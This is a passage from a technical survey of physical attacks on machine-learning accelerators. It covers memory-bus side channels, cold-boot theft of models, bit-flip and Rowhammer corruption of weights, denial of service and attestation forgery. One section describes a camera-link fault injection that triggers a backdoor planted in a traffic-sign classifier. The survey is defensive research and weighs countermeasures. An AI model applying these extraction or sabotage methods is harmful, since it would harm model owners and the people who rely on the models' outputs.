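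They then tested whether such an imperfect copy could help make adversarial examples, inputs with small changes that make a model give a wrong answer. The attacker crafted images on four substitute networks and tried them on the victim, a ResNet-18. An attack counted as a success only if the victim gave the wrong answer the attacker had chosen.

| Structure of the substitute networks | Success rate |
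|---|---|
| A mixture of well-known types | 14.6% |
| VGG family | 18.1% |
| DenseNet family | 25.5% |
| ResNet family, without the victim's exact design | 43% |
| Structure extracted by DeepSniffer | 75.9% |

An attacker who knew nothing about the victim would succeed 14.6–25.5% of the time, depending on which substitutes they chose. Knowing only the victim network's family raised the highest of these rates to 43%, an increase that accounts for about a third of the total improvement. The table covers only one victim network, so the gain could be quite different for others.

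The researchers used the built-in performance counters of an NVIDIA K40 to imitate what a probe would record, rather than attaching a real one. A real recording would probably be noisier, although their method tolerated artificial noise fairly well. Random errors of up to 30% in the measurements raised the average error rate from 8% to 16%.

Newer hardware and software also remove some of the information the attack uses. On large data-centre GPUs, HBM keeps the memory bus out of a probe's reach. DeepSniffer times each kernel from messages on the PCIe link, which CUDA Graphs and confidential mode both make harder. The attack is therefore better suited to edge devices and workstation cards with exposed memory.

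### When the addresses are encrypted too

Some secure designs use memory that accepts encrypted addresses. *Bandwidth Utilization Side-Channel on ML Inference Accelerators* (Banerjee, Wei and colleagues, 2021) shows that an attacker could still learn a network's structure from the amount of data crossing the bus at each moment. An accelerator splits a large layer into tiles small enough to fit on the chip and fetches them one after another. Each tile produces a burst of traffic, and the size and spacing of the bursts depend on the layer.

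Researchers ran six image classifiers on an accelerator built from a programmable chip. Every layer boundary their software reported for AlexNet and two VGG networks was real, but only a third were for ResNet-50, because many of its layers are very short. When given the correct boundaries, the software identified 95.3% of the layers, compared with about 83% when it used only the layers' running times. Identifying layers is therefore easy once the attacker knows their boundaries, but finding those boundaries is unreliable in deeper networks.

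The attacker in this experiment was a cloud operator reading a traffic counter, but a probe on an exposed bus could measure the same traffic. The attack also requires profiling the possible layers beforehand on the same type of accelerator.

### Hiding the pattern

Oblivious RAM (ORAM) prevents an observer who sees the memory addresses from telling which block of data the processor needed or whether it has used that block before. To read a block, the processor fetches a group of blocks and keeps the one it needs. It assigns that block a new random location and writes a group of blocks back with fresh encryption.

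Hu and colleagues estimate that this extra reading and writing takes up to ten times the memory bandwidth, which they consider impractical for GPUs. On the RTX PRO 6000, a tenfold increase in traffic would cut the maximum number of passes through a 16 GB model from 112 per second to about 11. An ORAM also does not by itself hide the number or timing of requests, so the bandwidth attack might still work.

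Adding dummy accesses has less overhead but is less effective. Shrivastava and Sarangi report that they broke all six earlier defences they examined, with at most 60,000 runs of the model. They estimate that this would take 8–10 hours on a real chip. One defence added 784 dummy writes to a layer's 1,568 real ones, but the attacker could discard the dummies because no later layer read them.

Random noise is vulnerable to averaging. A layer's real traffic is the same on every run, so an attacker can average many runs to estimate the sum of the real traffic and the average noise. If the chip's designers fixed the average noise at, say, 22,400 accesses, anyone who knows that number can subtract it to recover the real traffic. Shrivastava and Sarangi assume that an insider will eventually leak such a number.

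Hu and colleagues suggested that false links between layers might work better, with the accelerator reading back its own dummy writes, and a later defence called DNNCloak did this. Shrivastava and Sarangi could still identify the dummy writes, because the same contents were written each time and encryption with the same key did not hide the repetition. Other defences enlarge filters, pad the input, or merge and split layers. According to *SparseLock*, these add a lot of computation and still leave the links between layers visible.

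Shrivastava and Sarangi propose compressing the data before it leaves the chip. This shrinks the traffic by a factor the attacker does not know, so subtracting the average noise is no longer enough. They calculate that this multiplies the number of possible structures by about 10⁷⁰, and their design ran 15% faster than DNNCloak. Compression should protect an unusual network well, but if the model is one of a few dozen familiar designs, the attacker only has to choose among those.

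Fixed-rate traffic removes the variation in memory requests instead of adding noise to it. Banerjee and colleagues changed their accelerator to send requests of equal size at equal intervals, sending fake ones when it had nothing to fetch. Overall, fewer than one in 10,000 of the layer boundaries that the attacker's software then reported were real. The networks ran 14.6% slower on average and 19.3% slower in the worst case. Using the same tile size for every layer was simpler, but some settings they tried took up to twice as long as the best one.

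An overhead of 15–20% is tolerable for many products, but Banerjee and colleagues assumed that the accelerator already encrypted its addresses. Without that encryption, an attacker could still see one layer reading what another had written. Their accelerator also moved only 200 MB per second, roughly 9,000 times less than the RTX PRO 6000 can, so the overhead on a modern GPU could be quite different. Choosing the rate of memory traffic is a compromise, because a low rate slows the model down and a high one wastes bandwidth.

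### When the design is already public

The experiments in this section all used convolutional networks. Mohammadi and colleagues describe transformers, the type of network behind most current language models, as largely unexplored in side-channel research. Many transformers follow a published design, a stack of similar blocks, and differ mainly in the number of blocks, their width and some details. Developers who release a model's weights also publish these figures, so an attacker gains little by recovering the structure of such a model.

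The same information could still identify which model a device is running. In the original transformer design, a block that is d values wide has about 12 × d² weights. If the trace shows 403 MB of weights per block at 2 bytes each, the block has about 201 million weights, and

d = √(201,000,000 / 12) ≈ 4,096.

The attacker can count the blocks by counting how often the pattern repeats. Current models divide their weights in various ways, so comparing the trace with several published models would be safer than relying on this formula.

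Identification matters most when a company has adapted a freely available model and sells it inside a closed product. An attacker who recognises the original can download it and use it to craft adversarial inputs. The download would give them weights close to the target's, which DeepSniffer did not provide. The company's changes to the weights would stay hidden, since ordinary fine-tuning changes the values in memory but not their addresses.

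The addresses a language model accesses may reveal more about the user than about the developer. Before the first block, the model looks up each token of the text in a table that has one row for each token in its vocabulary. A table with 128,000 rows of 4,096 two-byte values is about 1 GB, far more than the on-chip cache can hold. Each lookup that reaches memory goes to an address that corresponds to a particular token. An attacker who knew the table's layout and could map it onto the memory chips might be able to read parts of a prompt or answer without decrypting anything.

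None of the studies above tested this, and caching or serving several users at once would make it harder. Fixed-rate traffic would not prevent it if the addresses remained readable. An ORAM could, and it would only need to cover the table. Each token needs just one 8 KB row, so even ten times that traffic would be tiny compared with the gigabytes of weights the model reads per token.

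## Recovering a model from memory that keeps its contents after power is cut

Recording a bus requires a running machine and a probe fast enough to keep up with it. An attacker can instead cut the power and read what remains in the DRAM, which takes a while to lose its contents. This is called a cold-boot attack. In *DeepFreeze*, Won, Chatterjee and colleagues (2021) used one to steal neural networks from a small computer attached to an edge accelerator. The stolen copies contained errors but were almost as accurate as the originals.

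### Why DRAM keeps data without power

A DRAM cell stores one bit as the presence or absence of charge on a capacitor. The charge leaks away, so a running machine refreshes every cell, typically every 32 or 64 milliseconds. *Improving DRAM Performance, Reliability, and Security by Rigorously Understanding Intrinsic DRAM Operation* (2023) notes that most cells can hold their data for much longer than this interval. The interval is short because a working computer cannot tolerate even rare errors.

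Without power, each cell decays to its ground state, which is 0 or 1 depending on how the manufacturer wired it. About half the bits in a typical block of data already match their ground state, so an error rate of 50% means nothing useful is left.

In *Lest We Remember*, Halderman, Schoen and colleagues (2008) measured how quickly memory decays after power is cut in six computers made between 1999 and 2007. Errors built up slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as the last cells decayed. At normal operating temperature, the fastest-decaying memory lost everything in about 2.5 seconds, while another still held some data after a minute. Cooling slows the decay. One module lost everything within 40 seconds at its operating temperature, but at −50 °C only 0.025% of its bits were wrong after the same time.

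Newer memory tends to lose its data faster after power is cut. In *Research of RAM data remanence times, part 2* (2025), the firmware company 3mdeb tested 12 DDR4 and DDR5 modules at about 18–19 °C without cooling. Most lost their useful data within about 3 seconds, and some lost it immediately. The exception was a 4 GB DDR4 module, which had 5.8% of its bits wrong after 20 seconds and took two minutes to lose everything. An 8 GB module from the same product line lost nearly everything immediately. 3mdeb ran each series only once, so the exact times are uncertain, but an attacker evidently can't predict from a module's type alone how long it will keep its data.

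### The model in the Raspberry Pi

Won and colleagues' target was a Raspberry Pi, a cheap single-board computer, with an Intel Neural Compute Stick 2 plugged into it. This is the same accelerator from which Treff later recovered a model by recording USB traffic. Won and colleagues did not attack the stick's own chip. They read the main memory of the Pi, which loads the model and passes it to the stick. (The paper calls this memory SRAM, the type used in caches, but it is DRAM.)

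Intel's OpenVINO software lets a developer encrypt the model's files on disk, but it must decrypt them before preparing the model for the stick, leaving a plaintext copy in the Pi's memory. The researchers also assumed that the developer had encrypted the Pi's storage card and set a password, but neither protects the memory of a running device. The Pi does not clear its main memory at startup, so an attacker who chills the memory and restarts the Pi with their own software can read what was there before. The attacker does not open any chip, although Isakov and colleagues list this kind of attack as invasive as well as probing.

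The researchers put the cost at under $10. They estimated that other physical methods of recovering a model needed equipment costing from $1,000 to more than $100,000.

The attacker then has to find the model in a copy of the whole memory, which requires knowing the format of OpenVINO's two model files. The first describes the layers and their connections as structured text. It begins and ends with known markers that the attacker can search for, and its vocabulary is so limited that they can correct damaged words much like spelling mistakes. The second holds the weights as unlabeled 32-bit numbers in layer order. The first file shows how many weights to expect, so the attacker looks for an unbroken run of that many numbers in a plausible range. Won and colleagues observed that trained weights usually lie between −5 and 5.

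Lee and colleagues describe knowing the format as the key requirement of the attack, and note that the format can be public when the software is open source.

### How accurate the copies were

The researchers recovered 99.96% of the memory's contents correctly at −30 °C, 99% at −20 °C and 62% at −10 °C, which is not far above the 50% expected by chance. Repeating the attack five times and taking the majority value of each bit did not help, because mostly the same cells failed each time. Halderman and colleagues had also found that cells decay in a largely fixed order.

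Won and colleagues tried the −30 °C attack 100 times on each of six image classifiers they had trained on small photographs. They recovered the architecture every time, and 0.04% of the weights contained errors. The copies lost at most 0.5% of the original's accuracy, so a classifier that was right 80% of the time would drop to 79.6% at worst.

The paper's error rates do not quite agree with each other. It also states that 0.00027% of ones turned into zeros and 0.000009% of zeros turned into ones. With equal numbers of each, the share of damaged 32-bit weights would be about

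32 × (0.00027% + 0.000009%) / 2 ≈ 0.0045%,

roughly a ninth of the reported 0.04%. Either rate is low enough to be consistent with the small loss of accuracy.

The researchers also tested adversarial examples on one of the classifiers. About 97.7% of those that fooled the original fooled the copy too. An attacker would need examples made with the copy to fool the original, but the models were so similar that the result would probably be much the same. The copies were less useful for reconstructing training data. When the researchers used them to generate examples resembling the training images, the original recognised far fewer of these than of examples generated from itself.

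### Why a few wrong bits do little harm

A cryptographic key with even one wrong bit cannot decrypt the data. For a 256-bit key in which half the bits are ones and a tenth of those have decayed to zero, Halderman and colleagues calculated that trying every key that differs from the decayed copy by the expected 12 bits would mean testing more than 2⁵⁶ candidates, or about 7 × 10¹⁶. They avoided this search by using other values that encryption programs compute from the key and keep in memory. These let them reconstruct nearly any 128-bit key for the AES cipher in a few seconds, even when 10% of the bits had decayed.

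A neural network doesn't need an exact repair, because its output depends on many weights and most bit errors barely change a weight. The weights in DeepFreeze had a sign bit, 8 exponent bits and 23 fraction bits, which represent the number

± (1 + fraction) × 2^(exponent − 127).

*RangeGuard* (Ko, Yeon and colleagues, 2026) analyzes how each kind of bit error affects a value in a 16-bit format with the same exponent but fewer fraction bits. A wrong fraction bit changes the value by at most half, and usually by much less. A wrong sign bit reverses the value's sign. A wrong exponent bit multiplies or divides the value by 2, 4, 16, 256 or more, up to 2¹²⁸. A single error can turn 0.5 into about 1.7 × 10³⁸, which could ruin the whole network's output.

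A weight grows in this way only when an exponent bit changes from 0 to 1. A change from 1 to 0 shrinks the weight towards zero, which is usually less harmful. The direction of the change depends on the ground state of the cells that hold the weights. The largest errors are the easiest to spot. Won and colleagues halved any weight outside the range from −5 to 5 until it fell within that range, and doubled any weight implausibly close to zero.

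### Repairing a badly damaged copy

Earlier cold-boot attacks had produced far more errors. To test their effect on a model, Won and colleagues turned 1% of the ones in their networks into zeros and 0.1% of the zeros into ones. Some copies lost as much as 70% of their accuracy, which would take a classifier from 80% to 24%.

They attributed the loss to small errors in the fraction bits, which are hard to detect. Their correction rule may also have contributed. If the highest exponent bit of a weight of 0.05 flips, the rule halves the resulting huge number until it reaches 3.2, which looks plausible but is still 64 times too large. At this error rate, that would happen to about one weight in a thousand.

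The researchers repaired the damaged copies by knowledge distillation, training each copy (the student) to imitate the outputs of the victim's model (the teacher). They first set implausible weights to zero, then ran images through the victim's model and trained the copy to produce the same probabilities for each class. To stop the copy from fitting a small set of images too closely, they left a random selection of weights unchanged at each training step.

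The attacker needs a working victim device that reveals these probabilities, but does not need the original training images. With 10,000 unlabelled photographs from another collection, the relative loss of accuracy fell to between 3% and 8%. With all 100,000, it fell to 1% or less.

The damaged weights were still useful. Three of the networks lost 34–36% accuracy when the researchers kept only the architecture and trained it from scratch on a tenth of the original images. The loss was 4–7% when they used the same images to repair the damaged copies instead.

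A repaired copy behaves like the victim without having the same weights. After repair, about 82% of adversarial examples with small changes transferred for the classifier from the earlier adversarial test, and 89% of those with larger changes did. Won and colleagues also repaired three larger image classifiers adapted from public models, where only the last layers were secret. With photographs from the other collection, these were 8–10% less accurate than the originals.

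### Errors in language models

Won and colleagues left bigger networks to future work, and language models may tolerate fewer errors. Ko and colleagues flipped random bits in models as they ran. At one error per billion bits, Llama-3.1-8B did no better than guessing on a multiple-choice test, while an image classifier, ResNet-50, was essentially unaffected. But these errors also affected intermediate results, which outnumbered the weights by more than 100 to 1 in a smaller Llama model. A cold-boot attack damages only the stored copy, so a stolen model might tolerate a higher error rate. The attacker would still have to find and correct the extreme values, since a single wrong exponent bit was occasionally enough to break the smaller model.

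Many deployed models store their weights as 8-bit integers, which have no exponent, so one error cannot produce an extremely large weight. *Rotated Robustness* (2026) tested OPT-125M, a small language model, with 0.03% of its weight bits flipped at random. The model performed close to normally in most of the 500 trials but failed badly in 26 (5.2%). In *SANAI* (2026), unprotected 8-bit language models fell to chance accuracy at every error rate tested, starting at 1%.

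These rates are close to the share of memory that Won and colleagues lost at −30 °C and −20 °C, respectively. If decay affects a model much as random errors do, a ten-degree difference could determine whether a stolen 8-bit model works before any repair.

### Clearing, encrypting and soldering memory

Won and colleagues suggested making the Pi clear its memory whenever it starts. Servers often do this already, because error-correcting memory has to begin in a known state. But as 3mdeb's *Conclusions from RAM data remanence tests* (2025) points out, an attacker can move removable memory modules to a machine that does not clear them. Halderman and colleagues note that error correction might even help the attacker by repairing some of the decay. *CODIC* (2021) proposes DRAM that destroys its own contents as soon as power returns, which would work in any machine.

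Software can also erase keys and models before the machine shuts down, but not if the attacker cuts the power first. Encrypting the memory with a key that stays in the processor's registers is safer, because registers normally lose their contents when the power goes off. *Tessera* (2026) proposes this for edge accelerators that share DRAM with their host. The weights stay encrypted in DRAM until the accelerator fetches them, and the key never enters DRAM. Such a design would have kept the plaintext model out of the Pi's memory.

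Researchers have preserved data in the on-chip memory of general-purpose processors through a power cut, and Lee and colleagues think the method might also work on accelerators. If so, it could expose keys stored on the chip.

Some desktop computers already encrypt their memory, so 3mdeb had to use firmware with Intel's memory encryption disabled to test its desktop DDR5 modules. Many other systems only scramble the data, partly to improve the electrical signal. According to *Dataplant* (2019), researchers have shown that scrambling does not protect against cold-boot attacks.

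When Won and colleagues reported their attack to Intel in March 2021, the company recommended running sensitive models in a secure enclave, which low-cost hosts like the Pi do not always have.

Soldering memory to the board prevents an attacker from simply moving a module, but the Pi's memory was not removable either. Wu, Skipper and Cui (2023), in *Cryo-Mechanical RAM Content Extraction Against Modern Embedded Systems*, extracted data from embedded devices with soldered memory chips. Tom's Hardware's *Robot Steals RAM Data by Freezing Chips in Chilling Cybersecurity Demo* reports that their machine presses the chilled chips into a socket on a data reader, and that the method worked on a Siemens industrial controller and a Cisco desk phone. Cui's 2023 talk, *Ice Ice Baby*, lists support for DDR1 to DDR3 memory, so the method may not work on newer types. Cui named memory encryption as the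 defence.

### The accelerator's own memory

No published study appears to have tried a cold-boot attack on an accelerator's own memory. *Memory Under Siege* (2025), a survey of attacks on memory, cites one study on recovering machine-learning models this way.

The nearest evidence comes from older graphics cards. Maurice, Neumann and colleagues found in *Confidentiality Issues on a GPU in a Virtualized Environment* that the cards cleared their memory between users only as a side effect of error correction, so software could otherwise read the previous user's data. But *A Survey of Techniques for Improving Security of GPUs* (2018) reports that a hard reboot removed the data, while resetting the GPU did not. Nobody cooled the cards in these tests, so the results do not show how long the memory could hold data when cold.

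Researchers disagree about whether to trust HBM. Lee and colleagues note that some treat it as being as safe as the chip because they share a package. Jain and colleagues assume that an attacker with physical access can read its raw contents, but do not demonstrate this. An attacker could not move HBM to another machine as they could a memory module, and it runs hot, which would speed up the loss of its contents after power is cut.

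The host may be an easier target, as it was in DeepFreeze. After a server sends a model to the GPU, parts of the model may stay in the server's DRAM until other data overwrites them. Unless the server encrypts its memory, an attacker might be able to recover those parts without touching the GPU.

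## Changing stored weights and blocking memory traffic

An attacker who can write to an accelerator's memory or send signals on its bus can change the model's weights, replace its inputs, bypass checks in the device's software or stop the machine from working. Lee and colleagues note that someone with access to the bus can alter addresses and request types as well as data. Banerjee and colleagues list bus hijacking, such as by connecting a malicious device over PCIe, as a threat to the integrity of weights, training data and users' queries.

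An accelerator that only runs inference never updates its weights, so a corrupted weight can affect every later output. Lee and colleagues point out that accelerators used for training often recover because they keep adjusting the weights.

### How far one bit can move a weight

The standard 16-bit floating-point format works like the 32-bit format of the weights in DeepFreeze, but has only 5 exponent bits and 10 fraction bits. Its numbers equal

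± (1 + fraction) × 2^(exponent − 15).

A weight of 0.5 has a fraction of 0 and an exponent of 14, or 01110 in binary. If the top exponent bit changes from 0 to 1, the exponent becomes 11110, or 30, and the weight becomes

2^(30 − 15) = 2^15 = 32,768.

If this weight multiplies an input of 0.1, it now adds about 3,277 to the layer's sum instead of 0.05, which is likely to outweigh all the other terms. Every weight between −2 and 2 has a 0 in this position, and most trained weights fall in that range. For weights in that range with a magnitude of 1 or more, the flip produces infinity or an invalid number.

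An 8-bit integer behaves differently. Its top bit counts for −128 and the others for 64, 32, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. The number 5 is 00000101, and flipping the top bit gives 10000101, or

−128 + 4 + 1 = −123.

Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Verification of Bit-Flip Attacks against Quantized Neural Networks*, give a similar example in which 85 becomes −43.

A quantized network stores its weights as small integers like these and multiplies each one by a scale factor, often the layer's largest weight divided by 127. If the largest weight is 0.635, each step is worth 0.005, and the flip changes the weight from 0.025 to −0.615. That is a large error for one weight, but the new value is still smaller in magnitude than the layer's largest weight.

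### Random errors and chosen ones

*Bit-Flip Attack* (Rakin, He and Fan, 2019) simulated random and chosen bit flips in ResNet-18, an image classifier with 93 million bits of 8-bit weights. Flipping 100 random bits lowered its accuracy by less than 1%. Flipping 13 chosen bits lowered it from 69.8% to 0.1%, the same as guessing among 1,000 categories. The top bit of a weight affects its value most, and about 12 of the 100 random flips would have hit one, nearly as many as the attacker's 13 flips in total. The damage must therefore depend heavily on which weights change, not just on how much they change.

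To choose the bits, Rakin and colleagues ran a small batch of images through the network and calculated how strongly each bit affected the network's error. They tried flipping the most sensitive bit in each layer, kept the flip that did the most harm, and repeated the search on the damaged network. On four smaller classifiers with 8-bit weights, the attack took between 6 and 31 flips. Lee and colleagues summarize the finding by saying that 10–20 chosen flips reduce a quantized network's accuracy to that of random guessing.

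Networks with many zero weights have another weak point, because an accelerator may save space by storing only the nonzero weights and their positions. Changing a position moves a weight to a different connection without altering its value. Lee and colleagues describe an attack that did this by changing less than 0.00005% of the stored model. In one example, an object detector correctly found a person and a horse, but after 30 bit flips it reported a chair.

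Both searches require full knowledge of the model, including its weights. An attacker who has recorded the model from an unencrypted bus would already have this. Abumandour, Ramichetty and colleagues (2026), in *Bit-Flip Attacks on Quantized Neural Networks without Knowledge of Model Parameters*, showed that an attacker can also attack a model without knowing its weights.

Their attack relies on the few numbers that quantized networks keep at higher precision, such as the biases in image classifiers and the normalization weights in language models, which help keep intermediate results in a steady range. In a version of ResNet-18 trained on small photographs, flipping one random bit among the high-precision numbers lowered accuracy by a median of 75 percentage points, while flipping one among the 8-bit weights had a median effect of zero. The 8-bit weights hold up to 99.8% of the bits in the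 convolutional networks they tested, so random errors rarely hit the high-precision numbers.

An attacker who knows the architecture can find these numbers by their size and precision and flip any of their bits. In simulations, Abumandour and colleagues reduced six convolutional networks and four language models to the level of random guessing in 81.5–100% of runs. Successful runs needed a median of 24 flips or fewer. Further training by the victim does not move the targets.

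Encryption might not stop this kind of attack. Memory traffic can reveal the architecture even when the data is encrypted, and any change to the high-precision numbers may be enough for the attack to work. An attacker could overwrite the right piece of ciphertext with junk, which the chip would then decrypt to an unpredictable value. To prevent this, the chip would also have to check the data's integrity.

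### Bit flips measured in GPU memory

The best measurements of these effects in a GPU's own memory come from Rowhammer attacks, which run in software and need no physical access to the machine. The results still matter for physical attacks because a flipped bit does the same damage to a model whatever caused it.

Each time a program opens a row of DRAM, the neighbouring rows lose a little charge. If the program opens the row enough times before the next refresh, a bit in a neighbouring row can flip. Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025), in *GPUHammer*, produced the first such flips on a discrete graphics card, an RTX A6000 with 48 GB of GDDR6 memory. The weakest cells they found flipped after one nearby row was opened about 12,300 times within a 23-millisecond refresh period.

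With the card's error correction turned off, the researchers found eight bit flips in four memory banks after testing each bank for about 30 hours. They found none on an A100, which has HBM, or on a laptop RTX 3080.

They then attacked five image classifiers with 16-bit weights from a program that shared the A6000 with them. Two of the four flips they tried changed the top exponent bit, as in the example of 0.5 above, and either one was enough to lower each classifier's accuracy from 57–80% to 0.12% or less. The other two changed fraction bits and had almost no effect. The attackers could not choose which weight they hit, so they moved the model around in memory and tried up to 50 times. With one of the damaging flips, eight tries were enough to remove more than 99% of the classifiers' accuracy on average.

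*GPUBreach* (Lin, Yan and colleagues, 2026) attacked the page tables on the same type of card, again without error correction. Page tables record which parts of memory each program may use. By corrupting an entry, the attackers' program could read and change any bit in the GPU's memory. This let it read the weights of a language model running on the card.

With this access, the researchers changed a single instruction in cuBLAS, NVIDIA's library for matrix arithmetic. The accuracy of the same five classifiers fell to about 0.1%, while their running time changed by less than 7%. Checking the weights would not have revealed the attack, because it left them intact. The researchers altered instructions at random for a day without finding one that harmed every model, but a systematic search found one in less than two hours. They also used the GPU to take control of the host computer.

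NVIDIA recommends turning on error correction as the main defence against Rowhammer. The GPU then stores extra bits with each block of data, which let it correct one wrong bit and detect two. On cards with GDDR memory, this takes up about 6% of the memory and can slow the card by up to 10%. GPUBreach found two cloud providers that left error correction off by default.

*GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) showed that error correction is not enough. Its method produced thousands of times more bit flips, which made it much more likely that two or three would fall in the same block.

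| Attack | Cards with flips | Error correction | Flips found |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPUHammer | RTX A6000 | Off | 16 per GB |
| GPUBreach | RTX A6000 | Off | 45 per GB |
| GPUThor | RTX A4000, A4500, A5000 and A6000 | Off | 72,000–377,000 per GB |
| GPUThor | RTX A6000 (the only card tested this way) | On | 94 errors detected but not corrected, and one undetected, in four banks |

The undetected error involved three flipped bits. The GPU treated them as a single-bit error and flipped a fourth bit that had been correct. The researchers used this error to take control of the host even though error correction was on.

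No flips appeared in tests of several other cards, including the RTX 4090, the L40 and the A30, which has HBM. Rowhammer may therefore not work on many of the GPUs that companies use for large models. But a physical attacker who can write to memory does not depend on weak cells. Error correction would also do less to stop such an attacker because it uses no secret key, so anyone who knows the scheme could in principle write false data with matching check bits.

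### Replacing inputs and avoiding software checks

A device's software may limit how many queries a user can make or reject inputs that look suspicious. Isakov and colleagues point out that an attacker can bypass these defenses by feeding inputs directly to the chip, for example to collect the many input-output pairs needed to train a copy of the model. The same access might help with the attack on skipped zeros, which needs exact input values that a camera might never produce.

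According to Isakov and colleagues, encrypted memory may prevent an attacker from inserting a chosen image, since without the key the attacker cannot write ciphertext that decrypts to it. But the sensor's image first has to travel to memory, often over an exposed link.

Oyama, Okura and colleagues (2023), in *Backdoor Attack on Deep Neural Networks Triggered by Fault Injection Attack*, attacked the link between a camera and a Raspberry Pi. They added a signal to the wires while the camera was sending an image, which put a small mark in one corner of the image. The camera stayed connected and worked normally when the attack was off.

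The mark triggered a backdoor, a hidden behaviour planted in a model during training. The researchers had made 5% of the training set marked pictures with a false label, so the model learned to give that label whenever the mark appeared. It recognized 91% of ordinary traffic signs, but the attack succeeded 83% of the time.

Earlier attackers put stickers on real signs, where people can see them. A sticker's position in the picture also changes with the camera's distance and angle, which makes the backdoor less reliable. A mark added to the picture as it travels over the wires always appears in the same place. Oyama and colleagues imagine an attacker who hides the device in a shared car, sets it to switch on when the car approaches a particular sign, and leaves.

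The experiment did not target an accelerator, and the attack needed a model that already had a backdoor. The first limitation is probably minor, because the attack alters the image before any processor receives it, so an accelerator would have received the same altered image. The need for a backdoor is a bigger obstacle, because without one a small mark in the corner might do nothing, and the attacker would have to alter the image more elaborately.

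An attacker who only wants a wrong answer may find it simpler to overwrite the result on its way back to the host than to change the input.

### Stopping the machine

Isakov and colleagues say that denial of service works only on networks whose running time depends on the input. This limit applies only to attackers who send queries, because they have to find inputs that make the network do more work. Recurrent networks, which process a sequence step by step, are vulnerable to such queries, as are networks that stop early on easy inputs. Isakov and colleagues also warn that fake accesses on the bus can disrupt a device that encrypts its memory.

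An attacker with access to the bus can delay the accelerator's data without changing the amount of work it does. This can slow any neural network that relies on off-chip memory.

Most language models are exposed to both kinds of attack. Each token takes a similar amount of work, but the number of tokens depends on the prompt. A user can therefore keep the machine busy remotely by asking for very long answers.

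If fake accesses take up a share f of the memory bandwidth, and memory bandwidth alone limits the model's speed, each pass through the model takes 1 / (1 − f) times as long. If fake accesses used half the bandwidth, the RTX PRO 6000's limit of 112 passes per second through a 16 GB model would fall to 56.

Isakov and colleagues report no experiment of this kind, and a real attack might not slow the machine so smoothly. A single controller normally sets when each chip on a memory bus may send. An intruder's signals could collide with the controller's and cause errors well before they used up much bandwidth.

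An attacker could also use errors to stop the machine. PCIe devices check each packet and resend damaged ones, so occasional interference slows the link and constant interference can bring it down. To keep the camera link working, Oyama and colleagues had to avoid disturbing the control signals that the two devices use to coordinate, and they note that too strong a signal would make the system fail. Stopping a link is therefore probably easier than changing its data in a useful way.

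An attacker can also use integrity checks to stop a device. An accelerator should not use altered data, and if it shuts down when it detects some, changing one bit is enough to halt it. The closest measurement comes from the GPUThor tests with error correction on. When the A6000 finds an error it cannot correct, it ends every running program and stays unusable until someone resets it.

Lin and colleagues caused about one such error per hour, or one every 1.02 hours on average. They took 0.3 hours as the time to restart a cloud machine, a figure from research on other GPUs. The share of time lost would be

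0.3 / (1.02 + 0.3) ≈ 22.7%,

or about 5.5 hours a day. They calculated this loss and did not measure it on a running service.

Some of the damage lasts beyond the reset. After each uncorrectable error, the card permanently replaces the affected row with one of the bank's eight spares. A ninth error in the same bank marks the card as defective, which happened to the A6000 within 18 hours. The A100 and later data-centre GPUs can limit the disruption to the program that hit the error, so other users' work continues.

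Error correction is designed for accidental errors and can miss deliberate changes. A cryptographic integrity check catches deliberate changes much more reliably, but this also gives an attacker a more dependable way to force a shutdown. Whether this is a good trade depends on the device. A medical scanner that shuts down is safer than one that gives wrong diagnoses, but shutting down a security camera would help a burglar.

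An attacker with physical access could also stop the machine by unplugging it, so interfering with the bus is only worth the effort if they want the failure to look like an ordinary fault or to happen after they have left.

### What attackers have done with physical access

*Triggering Stealthy Feature Map Backdoors via Physical Fault Injection* (Hommes, Dankbaar et al., 2026) lists earlier physical attacks that used lasers, electromagnetic pulses, or brief disturbances to the power supply or clock signal to cause errors in neural-network hardware. None of the listed attacks wrote to a memory bus, but Hommes and colleagues were not looking for bus attacks, so some may exist.

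Two of the attacks come close to the effects described above. In one, researchers aimed electromagnetic pulses at Intel's Neural Compute Stick 2, and 21% of the pulses caused wrong answers. In the other, pulses corrupted weights in the permanent memory of a board with a programmable chip, which lowered the network's accuracy by up to 40%. A physical attacker can therefore make an accelerator give wrong answers without opening it. But the attackers had little control over which bits changed, so these results are closer to random errors than to the 13 bit flips that Rakin and colleagues chose.

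Changing chosen bits on a graphics card's memory bus would be much harder than marking a picture on a camera link. The RTX PRO 6000 moves 1,792 GB per second over 512 data wires, so each wire carries

1,792 × 8 / 512 = 28 gigabits per second.

Even on the camera link, which ran at about 1 gigabit per second, Oyama and colleagues found that small timing errors could make the tampering fail. Edge devices use slower memory and are probably easier targets.

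PCIe may offer a better opportunity, because an attacker who altered an unencrypted model while it was loading would need to change only a few bits once, and the accelerator would keep using the altered weights. Hermes recorded traffic on this link but did not change it. An earlier attack called Thunderclap, which Lin and colleagues mention in *GPUBreach*, used a malicious device attached to a computer to exploit weaknesses in the operating system. Interposers have also tampered with writes to servers' main memory. Both attacks targeted the host, not the accelerator.

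Three effects on accelerators are still inferred from software attacks and from how buses work: changing chosen weights over the bus, slowing the chip with fake accesses, and halting it by tampering with its memory traffic. Replacing inputs has more direct support because Oyama and colleagues did it over physical wires, though the wires were connected to a Raspberry Pi rather than an accelerator.

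## Reading encrypted server memory to pass off an unprotected GPU as protected

A confidential GPU depends on its host computer, because prompts and weights pass through the host's confidential virtual machine before they reach the GPU. Customers rely on attestation to check that this virtual machine is genuine. In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company van Schaik disclosed *TEE.fail*, an attack that extracts the key behind Intel's attestation from a server's encrypted memory. With this key, they made an AI service with no hardware protection pass the checks for a protected one.

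The TEE.fail attack builds on Membuster, in which Lee and colleagues read the addresses on a memory bus but not the encrypted data. The TEE.fail researchers built their recording equipment from second-hand parts for under $1,000, and compare this with an earlier figure of $170,000. That comparison overstates the drop, because $170,000 was the purchase price of one analyser in the Membuster paper, which also listed others for rent from $6,500 a month. Largely the same group had already brought the cost below $1,000 with WireTap, an attack disclosed in September 2025. According to SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security*, WireTap used a passive interposer to extract an attestation key from a server with SGX. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* says this took under 45 minutes. WireTap worked on DDR4 memory, and TEE.fail extended the method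 to the newer DDR5 and to TDX, the Intel technology that protects many hosts of confidential GPUs.

### Why equal data gives equal ciphertext

The original SGX, which Intel designed for desktop and laptop processors, had stronger memory protection than today's servers. It kept a version number for each protected block of memory, arranged these numbers in a tree, and stored the top of the tree inside the processor. Writing the same data twice produced two different ciphertexts, and the processor could detect if someone replaced the data with an old copy.

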